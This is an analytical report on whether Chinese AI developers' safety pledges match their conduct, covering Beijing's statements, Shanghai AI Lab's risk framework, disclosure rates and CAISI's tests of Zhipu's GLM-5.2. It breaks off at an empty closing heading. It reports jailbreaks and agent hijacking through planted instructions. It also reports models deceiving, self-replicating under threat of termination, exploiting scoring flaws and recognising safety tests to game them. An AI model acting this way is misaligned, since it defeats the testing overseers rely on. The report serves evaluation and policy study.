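# Chinese AI companies' safety commitments, and whether their conduct matches Beijing's statements on AI risk

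## What Beijing says about AI risk and what the companies signed

Since 2024 Beijing has warned more and more strongly about the dangers of advanced AI, and Chinese AI companies have signed two sets of voluntary safety promises. Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, was the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 (the Seoul commitments). In December 2024 seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic pledge, the AI Safety Commitments of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, or AIIA (the AIIA commitments). Neither pledge is legally binding, so its value depends on what the companies then publish and release.

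The promises matter most for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers give these models safeguards, which are training and filters meant to stop them from helping people cause harm. A user can get around safeguards with a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. An attacker can also get around them through agent hijacking, which means planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent acts for the attacker. The larger fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down an AI system.

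What a developer can do about a dangerous model depends on how it released the model. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. While the file stays on the company's own servers, the company can filter requests, block a customer, repair a fault or switch the model off. An open-weight model is one whose file anyone can download, run and modify. Once others have downloaded the file, the developer has no control over their copies, even if it deletes its own. The file does not include the server's filters, and anyone who has it can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, concedes in its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, that simple back-end safeguards are hard to apply to open-source models.

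A safety framework is a developer's published account of which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it considers intolerable and what it does when a model reaches that level. A red line is an outcome or level of risk that the developer treats as unacceptable. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, adds a lower yellow line as an early warning. A system card is published with a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Outside testers of Chinese models include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation that co-wrote Shanghai AI Lab's framework.

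### Beijing's position, 2023 to 2026

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk from the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023. Two weeks earlier it had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, sees this as part of a pattern in which Beijing starts a domestic project, framed in the Party's own terms, shortly before it joins the international one.

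In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting on domestic goals held about twice a decade, issued a decision that included a call for new oversight systems to keep AI safe. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), the meeting grouped AI safety with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, and a Party study guide added that safety must not be sacrificed for development. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was launched in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, rather than the state institute for testing frontier models that many observers had expected. Its founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. But *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*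 (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget of its own, and called it more of an engagement platform than a supervision system.

In July 2025, the Chinese government released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which describes AI as an international public good that also carries "unprecedented risks and challenges". The plan proposes shared platforms for safety testing, emergency response, a global framework for sharing information about threats, and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) welcomed the plan's detail but doubted that it would have much effect, because it came out under the banner of the World AI Conference in Shanghai and no agency was publicly responsible for carrying it out.

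The AI Safety Governance Framework is the clearest record of how Beijing's position on loss of control has changed. It has appeared each September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the wording of the first two versions. The 2024 text could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, a year later, added a sudden "leap" in intelligence before those steps, and a governance principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Version 3.0, of September 2026, goes further, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). It says that AI has already demonstrated a "self-accelerating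 trend", and that whether this trend could exceed human control demands attention and vigilance. If the two press accounts are a fair guide, the main change is that version 3.0 describes as already under way an acceleration that version 2.0 described only as possible.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, also said at the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". In the same speech, as printed in People's Daily (2026), he asked how safety can be guaranteed once algorithms take part in decisions, and then urged countries to encourage open source and sharing. He did not treat safety and openness as conflicting, though for the most capable models they plainly can.

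On 3 November 2026, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news outlet ifeng reported. The same month, Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

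Strong official language about a risk does not always mean that governing it is a high priority. In November 2025 CAICT ranked risks by their priority for governance, based on severity, likelihood and technical maturity, and rated loss of control "medium-low", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT reasoned that the harm would be very great but was unlikely soon, so the risk called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Official wording became sharper in 2026, after this ranking, and CAICT may rank the risk differently now.

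### What the law requires

Most of these statements are not binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that version 2.0 of the governance framework is not a regulatory document, though it may preview technical standards and perhaps regulation. The Third Plenum's call is authoritative inside the Party, but it creates no duties for companies until an agency writes them.

The binding rules are older and narrower. Under interim measures of July 2023, anyone who offers a chatbot or image generator to the public in China must register it with the government. The developer tests the model against a bank of questions, gives the cyberspace regulator access before release, and needs approval from both the provincial and the national authority. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had completed the process, 238 of them in that year. Concordia AI likens the process to a licensing regime. The question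 bank follows a technical document from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, which mainly covers content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations. The document also mentions longer-term dangers such as deception and self-replication.

Newer rules extend this system. A regulation on AI companions, covered in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), took effect on 15 July 2026. Under joint guidelines from May 2026, developers of AI agents should improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI, but according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, this is a policy signal that creates no new obligations for developers. The regulator does enforce the content rules.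 In the first stage of one 2026 campaign, it dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million items of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

A general AI law has been on and off the agenda since the State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023. Later legislative plans were vaguer, but in July 2026 the planning agency promised to speed up the law, and it renewed that promise in November. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued that further measures after such a law should let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI, as a "safety valve". This power would be a state counterpart to the central promise of the Seoul commitments.

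### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which has eight numbered paragraphs and applies only to frontier AI. Three of its promises matter most here.

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how the company chose those thresholds, and give specific examples. Each company also had to say what it would do if a model reached a threshold. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

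The promise is strong in form but leaves companies considerable discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may revise its approach if it publicly explains the change. It may also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. Outsiders can still check whether a company has a framework, whether it specifies an intolerable level of risk, and whether a release was consistent with it.

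Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that it was "imperative" to prioritise robust safety measures. Singer reports that the organisers approached several Chinese companies before the summit. MLex (2025) reported that the British government added MiniMax and 01.AI to the list on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris meeting, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba were still not on the list in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025).

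### The AIIA commitments

Far more of the industry signed the domestic pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Its first signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group, ByteDance's cloud arm Volcano Engine, iFlytek, SenseTime and the state carriers China Mobile and China Telecom (through its AI subsidiary). Among the younger model developers, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, did not, and it was also missing from the Seoul list as enlarged in February 2025.

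The companies made six promises, which the table sets beside the nearest passages of the Seoul text.

| AIIA promise | Nearest Seoul passage | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| I. Appoint a safety leader and team; set "realistic" risk baselines; take "appropriate" measures for open-source releases; manage risk through development and deployment | Paragraphs I (risk assessment), II (thresholds), VI (roles and resources) | Seoul signatories must say what risk is intolerable, and why. Only the AIIA text has a line on open source |
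| II. Have specialists attack-test models before release or update; test reasoning and reliability, including in industry, education, health care, finance and law | Paragraph I; opening pledge on internal and external testing | The Seoul tests are for "severe and novel threats" and may involve outside evaluators and governments. The AIIA tests centre on reliable everyday use |
| III. Protect training data against poisoning; encrypt operational data and restrict access | No close counterpart | The Seoul text is concerned with the theft of unreleased weights |
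| IV. Monitor hardware and software; run penetration tests; prepare for incidents | Paragraph III; opening pledge on cybersecurity | The AIIA text is more detailed |
| V. Disclose safety measures and each model's capabilities, limits and risks | Paragraphs VII and VIII; opening pledge on public reporting | Seoul signatories must also publish a framework and explain what part outsiders play |
| VI. Study risks in frontier uses such as agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements"; share the findings | Paragraph V; opening pledge on research | Seoul signatories must keep improving their ability to hold risk below the thresholds |

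The Chinese and Seoul texts both call for responsible staff, testing before release, disclosure, and research. Singer found some of the language identical and thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. The Chinese companies promised more on data and infrastructure. They also made a commitment on open source, where Chinese developers are most competitive, that has no equivalent in the Seoul text. However, it calls only for "appropriate" measures, so each company can decide what those are.

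The AIIA text does not match the second and fourth Seoul paragraphs, because it contains no threshold of intolerable risk and no promise to hold a model back. Its nearest phrase is "risk baselines", which could equally mean a minimum standard of protection or a ceiling on danger. The text does not specify what happens if a model falls on the wrong side of a baseline. A company could test a model, find a severe risk, disclose it in the documentation and release the weights anyway without breaking any explicit promise.

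Singer suggests that the pledge omits red lines because they might look too restrictive at a time when the government wants to show that it embraces AI, after its crackdown on technology companies in the Covid years did lasting damage. That is conjecture, but the omission is unlikely to come from ignorance. CAICT, which drafted the pledge, now advises companies to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, and cites OpenAI's rule that only models at or below a set risk level may be deployed. CAICT presents this as good practice, and the pledge has not changed to require it. In the same report, CAICT summarizes the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release, which leaves out the part that the Chinese pledge lacks.

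The AIIA commitments have one advantage over the Seoul commitments because they are closer to the state. The industry ministry backs CAICT and guides the alliance, and earlier AIIA recommendations formed the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company therefore has some reason to treat the pledge as a sign of future regulation. But the pledge sets no deadline, whereas the Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit.

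### The dispute over the 2025 follow-up

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference, CAICT and other members of CnAISDA presented CnAISDA's revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework (*中国人工智能安全承诺框架*, 2025). The first five promises did not change in substance. The sixth now commits companies to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings, but drops the earlier mention of agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements". The revision adds a seventh promise, on international cooperation, but still has no intolerable-risk threshold and no promise to withhold a model.

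Elmgren and his co-authors wrote in October 2025 that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". A reader replied under the article that this was highly misleading. The reader said the "second round" was only the alliance's plan for future work, so companies had not signed it yet, and that DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed in July 2025 how they carried out the first commitments.

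CAICT's publications support parts of each account. The July text is more than a work plan, since it consists of seven promises in the voice of those making them. But the members of CnAISDA launched it, and according to CAICT's announcement, the framework would be put into practice later, together with the companies that had signed. The announcement doesn't list company signatories, so little can be inferred from DeepSeek's absence. Honor, Vivo, ZTE and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin joined the original pledge in 2025, raising the number of companies behind it from 17 to 22.

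CAICT confirms that 18 companies disclosed 43 practices in July 2025, on subjects such as safety teams, risk baselines and red-team methods. At least four of the 22 signatories were therefore missing. CAICT's report does not name the 18, so whether DeepSeek was among them is unconfirmed. Concordia AI found the disclosures "relatively generic" and uninformative about individual companies, so even a confirmed entry from DeepSeek would prove little about its models.

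### Three tests

Comparing words with conduct raises three questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether the texts agree with each other and with what Beijing says. The two pledges agree on testing and disclosure but not on intolerable risk. The second is whether the companies publish what they promised, whether a safety framework under Seoul or an account of risks and limits under the AIIA text. The third is whether risk changes what they release, so that a worrying test result leads them to delay a model, restrict it or keep its weights private. A company can publish a well-written document without letting risk affect its releases, or hold a model back without ever having published a rule that required it.

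None of this directly shows whether Beijing is sincere. The government signed neither pledge, and the companies that did also have customers, investors and competitors to think about. If a company publishes no framework, officials may not care, may have asked for something else, such as the content tests, or may have made their demands in private. A company that delays a release may be protecting its reputation abroad. Because the ministry had a role in the AIIA commitments, poor compliance with them reflects on the state to some degree. But a binding rule on severe risk, which an agency enforced against a model the company wanted to release, would be better evidence of what the state intends.

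## Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework and what the industry publishes

Both pledges let the companies decide which tests to run and what result is too dangerous. Shanghai AI Lab has proposed detailed answers to both questions. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the lab and the Beijing Academy of AI as the state-backed laboratories that anchor AI work in their cities. It also counts Shanghai AI Lab's head, Zhou Bowen, among the Chinese scientists who speak out most about AI risk. The lab develops its own models, the Intern series, and tests other developers' models. It also helps write official standards. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, lists the lab among the drafters of its document on generative AI safety, along with Baidu and Alibaba Cloud.

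In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The same month, the lab applied the framework to 18 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025). The lab cites a principle it calls the "AI-45° Law", under which safety should advance in step with capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph.

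### From a threat to a zone

The framework uses three factors to analyze risk. The deployment environment is where the model runs and what it can reach from there. The threat source is who or what would cause the harm, which may be a criminal or the model itself. The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen. The lab defines a red line, which is an outcome it considers unacceptable, and then works out which combinations of the three factors could lead to it. These scenarios mark the yellow lines.

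A model that has crossed neither line is in the green zone, and its developer can deploy it routinely while continuing to monitor it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen its mitigations and control the deployment. In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk adequately. The red-zone rule is close to the Seoul promise to hold a model back, and the AIIA commitments contain no such promise.

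In cyber offence, for example, the unacceptable outcome might be an attack that shuts down a city's hospitals. The environment might be a model with internet access and hacking tools, facing poorly defended hospital networks, and the threat source might be a criminal gang that lacks skilled hackers. The lab then asks what the model would have to contribute. It distinguishes between uplift, where the model helps people carry out steps they could not manage alone, and autonomy, where the model runs the whole attack, from scouting the target to doing the damage.

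The lab tests for uplift with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. To test for autonomy, it checks whether the model can go from analysing a weakness to producing a working attack on its own. None of the 18 models did well enough to cross the yellow line for cyber offence, so all were in the green zone, where the framework calls only for monitoring.

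These tests measure only one of the three factors, the model's capability. Someone still has to judge who would misuse the model and in what setting. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can influence all three factors, for example by limiting the tools the model can use and blocking suspicious customers. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model anywhere, so capability is the only factor the developer could have changed.

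### What the lab found

The 18 models came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thirteen were open-weight. Eight of the 18 were Chinese, six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. The lab included none of its own models. The table shows the results and what the lab added in its next round of testing.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | New work in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
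| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line | Harder attack scenarios; automated defence |
| Biological and chemical risk | The lab could not rule out the yellow zone for most models | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Newer models persuading other models; training to resist manipulation |
| Strategic deception | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Effects of small amounts of bad training data |
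| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents that extend their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Copying under threat of termination |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned | None |

No model crossed a red line, but the lab found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newer models. It did not assign collusion to a zone because a model's capability alone is not enough to assess that risk.

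On biological and chemical risks, the lab concluded that it could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and that a firmer answer would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. Its tests covered models' ability to find errors in laboratory protocols, their knowledge of hazardous biology and chemistry, and their refusal of inappropriate requests. High scores suggest that a model could lower the technical barrier for someone attempting to make a weapon, but they don't show how much it would help someone who lacks materials, equipment and practical skill.

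The framework doesn't fit open-weight models well. Most of the 18 models, so at least ten, were in the yellow zone for persuasion, which calls for controlled deployment. Only five of the 18 were proprietary, so at least five of the models in the yellow zone were open-weight. Their developers had already published the weights, so it was too late to control deployment. An assessment of such models has to come before release to have any effect, but the lab tested only models that were already available.

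### Version 1.5 and framework 2.0

On 15 February 2026, the lab released version 1.5 of its technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The lab tested 13 newer models, including eight from six Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. DeepSeek, which had two models in the first round, had none in this one. The lab again left out its own models.

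The team made its benchmark for autonomous cyberattacks harder by adding 17 complex scenarios, for a total of 32 environments. In the capture-the-flag exercises, models solved easy and medium tasks quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They tended to succeed on the first attempt or not at all, because they rarely found and fixed their own mistakes. The results cover models available by 31 January 2026. They are a poor guide to the models of that autumn, because models' hacking ability rose steeply later in the year.

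The team also tested how a safe model might become unsafe. Even when just 1–5% of the training data was flawed, models became dishonest in unrelated areas. Agents that built up their own memory and tools learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored and reused unsafe tools. Explicit safety reminders gave only superficial protection. They also watched OpenClaw, an AI agent, interact with other agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and found no clear sign that this made it less safe.

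The biggest change was that the lab now tested remedies as well as risks. One training method reduced by up to 62% how far models shifted their opinions under manipulation, without harming their general capabilities. Another set an attacking AI against a defending one to find and repair weaknesses in computer systems. Developers can use such methods to respond to a yellow result. Version 1.5 added no new biological or chemical tests, although the lab had said in July 2025 that this area needed deeper assessment.

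The framework has since reached version 2.0, which DeepSeek has used to assess its own models. The framework can influence the industry only when companies choose to use it, because Shanghai AI Lab has no authority over them. The lab can place a competitor's model in the red zone, but it cannot stop the model's release or require the competitor to run the tests.

### Who checks the models

Concordia AI helped write the framework and also tests models against it, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it describes as an independent safety evaluation effort. In the platform's report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This finding is awkward for the industry because Beijing was increasingly warning about loss of control, and it suggests that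 Concordia AI does not shape its results to please the government.

The double role is still a weakness. Concordia AI doesn't sell models, so it has less to gain from a lenient result than a developer would. But it has a stake in the framework's success, and testers who helped set a yellow line may not notice if it is in the wrong place. Shanghai AI Lab has a more direct conflict, because it competes with some of the developers whose models it grades. These problems don't make the results wrong, but they would matter less if an organisation that had no part in writing the framework repeated the tests and published the results for each model.

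In July 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, released safety and security evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. CAICT uses its own scale, so a "high" rating does not put a model in Shanghai AI Lab's red zone. Still, the ratings show that a body close to the state found serious problems in Chinese models. CAICT anonymises most of the results it reports, so customers often cannot tell which company's model has the problem.

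### How often companies publish test results

The companies could fill this gap themselves, and the AIIA signatories promised to disclose each model's capabilities, limits and risks. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, measured how often Chinese developers publish safety results. *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), China Economic Review's summary of a Reuters report, gives the main figures. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun.

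SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results specific to each released model and did not count general statements about a company's safety work. It found such results for 31 releases (3.6%). Only nine releases (1.1%) had results at or before launch, while the other 22 had them only after launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases (95%).

The 95% figure is closer to what the companies promised than the more widely quoted 3.6%, because they could keep that promise with a written statement, without publishing a test score. But neither figure measures compliance. The count begins in 2021, so it includes years of releases that no pledge covered. It also includes Moonshot, which did not sign, though at least seven of the nine companies did. A fairer measure would cover only signatories' releases since 2025.

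The count also gives a minor release the same weight as a flagship. Chinese developers often publish one model in several sizes, and a developer that carefully tested only the largest would score badly, even though the largest is usually the most dangerous. If SemiAnalysis had weighted releases by capability or number of users, the share might have been higher. Weighting probably wouldn't make the timing look much better, though, because only nine releases in almost six years had results by launch.

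Companies may also have run tests that they never published. Under Chinese law, a company that registers a model with the internet regulator must submit a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. Companies have made more than 6,000 filings, including 67 by Alibaba and three by DeepSeek. Much of this unpublished testing, however, follows the official question bank, which focuses on content, so a long report could contain little about whether a model helps with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

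All 857 releases are Chinese, so the count cannot show whether American developers do better. Some American developers also publish little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to 8 November 2025, found major gaps in disclosure at xAI and Meta as well as at Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Its reviewers concluded that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. Poor reporting is therefore not unique to China, although all the Chinese companies in the index were among the weaker reporters.

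Published results have also become harder to trust, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. An American model, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, scored highest in the study, which the firm Neo Research conducted, at nearly 80%. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the firm's co-founder Clement Neo said the main difference was that Western labs such as Anthropic had invested heavily in research on this problem, while Chinese labs had concentrated on capability. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised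 the test could earn an undeserved green rating.

### Three releases in autumn 2026

SemiAnalysis stopped counting in mid-September 2026. In the following two months three large Chinese developers made choices that its figures do not capture.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. The released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and Moonshot made its weights public on 4 November.

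Removing training material suits an open-weight model better than server filters or trained refusals do, because it still has an effect after users download the weights. The missing knowledge is hard to add, since the user has to find suitable material and train the model on it. This protection is only partial, as the 81% figure shows. A model that is very good at programming can work out much of what it needs for hacking without being trained on attacks.

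Moonshot provided one of the clearest cases of a Chinese developer giving up capability for safety, but as far as is known it had signed neither pledge, so its conduct cannot count as compliance. Its reasons could include customers abroad, fear of regulation or real concern about misuse. The pledges may also have influenced it indirectly by changing what people expect of a developer.

Tencent, which did sign the AIIA commitments, took a similar step with Hy4, launched on 4 November. It limited the cybersecurity data in the model's training to reduce the risk of misuse in cyberattacks and harmful biological research, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026). In its announcement, Tencent promised to publish the weights and system cards "in the coming days", with a focus on cybersecurity and biological safety. The system card is 81 pages long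 and includes outside evaluations. This is much closer to what the AIIA commitments call for than most earlier Chinese releases, which came with no such disclosure.

TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reported that the weights came out on 20 November, which was 16 days after the launch. A card published in between would count as late by SemiAnalysis's measure, because people could already use the model. But for an open-weight model, releasing the weights is the step that no one can reverse, so a card published before then gives outsiders a chance to raise problems while the developer can still act on them.

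Both companies were responding to cyber and biological misuse, which are also central concerns of Western safety frameworks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) had warned against reading the AIIA pledge as proof that China shares Western worries about AI, and called the pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence". That caution was reasonable, because the pledge covers so many kinds of risk. Leaving hacking material out of a flagship model is stronger evidence of a shared concern than the pledge, because the developer gives up some capability.

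Alibaba's choice is harder to interpret. In mid-November it launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but did not release the weights, Bloomberg reported. Withholding the weights reduces risk whatever the motive, because Alibaba keeps control of the model. It also makes customers pay Alibaba for access and keeps competitors from copying the model. Liu and colleagues had already listed the earlier Qwen3-Max as proprietary in February 2026, alongside an open-weight Qwen3 model. Alibaba was therefore keeping a flagship model closed months before that autumn's safety measures, which makes a commercial explanation more likely.

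## Zhipu: a Seoul signatory and its open-weight models

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, more than eight months before any other Chinese company, so it has had the most time to carry them out. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, in Beijing in 2019. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, listing in Hong Kong, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). By July its market value had risen from about $7 billion to about $65 billion, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* linked the rise to GLM-5.2, which came closer to the leading American models in coding and agent tasks. Zhipu therefore has a strong commercial reason to keep releasing better models quickly.

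### The missing framework

The easiest Seoul promise to check is the one to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, and Zhipu missed that deadline. Eight months after the summit, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks which developers have published such policies. The December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Of the twenty signatories at the time, the eight not listed were Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, plus IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

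Twelve of the seventeen non-Chinese signatories had published a safety policy, but none of the three Chinese signatories had. MiniMax and 01.AI signed only days before the deadline, but so did Nvidia and Magic, which both published policies. From July 2025, the Chinese companies also had a domestic example in Shanghai AI Lab's framework.

Some of the published policies also fall short of the Seoul text. METR found that nine of the twelve include capability thresholds and nine include conditions for halting a deployment, but only eight include both. Fewer than half of the twenty signatories had therefore published roughly what they promised. Other signatories also fell short, but Zhipu had not published even a weak policy that outsiders could compare with its releases.

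Zhipu showed little sign of catching up in 2026. It reported no test results on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards for GLM-5.2, which it released in June. Its August documentation for GLM-5.3 includes cyber scores but no threshold or reference to a framework. METR's December 2025 list is still the latest firm evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI.

### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

Without a framework, outsiders have to judge Zhipu by its models. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI's assessment, dated 8 July, tested the model by downloading the weights and running them on CAISI's own servers without added filters, as someone hosting the model privately would. CAISI used the compressed version that Zhipu appears to serve to customers. To check its set-up, it reproduced two of Zhipu's published scores.

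For the safeguard and security tests, CAISI ran the American models through their developers' online services, with the filters that ordinary users face. The comparison therefore reflects what a person could get from each model in practice. It doesn't show how Zhipu's own online service would respond, because that service may add filters.

| Test | Set-up | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious cyber requests | 30 requests with a stated harmful purpose, alone and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
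| Developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws) | Ten tasks of up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Scored for willingness and detail, not accuracy | Answered more often than the US models tested, less often than the other Chinese ones |
| Hijacking with public attacks | The best of 31 known attacks, planted in emails, calendar entries and documents | Never hijacked |
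| Hijacking with tailored attacks | An automated search for attacks that work on the particular model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed US ones |

The first two results are consistent, given how the requests were worded. Each of the 30 requests stated a harmful purpose, while the exploit tasks looked like ordinary technical work. GLM-5.2 seems to have responded more to the stated purpose than to the danger of the task. That offers little protection against an attacker who doesn't reveal their purpose. But a developer cannot simply make the model refuse all exploit work, because security researchers also write exploits to find out how serious a flaw is.

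The hijacking results are the most favourable to Zhipu. Resistance to hijacking protects the person using the model from someone else, so the user has no reason to remove it. Refusals protect other people from the user, and retraining can remove them, so CAISI describes its misuse results as a lower bound. In the jailbreak tests, public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, but those tests did not measure the effect of such retraining.

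CAISI belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI as a rival, but it reported results in Zhipu's favour as well as against it. Outsiders can also check its capability tests. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Zhipu, whose interests are opposed to CAISI's, later published a similar score of 24.4% for the model on the same benchmark. Nobody outside CAISI can repeat the safeguard and hijacking tests exactly, because CAISI keeps those questions and attacks private.

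CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 matched the cyber ability of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

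### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

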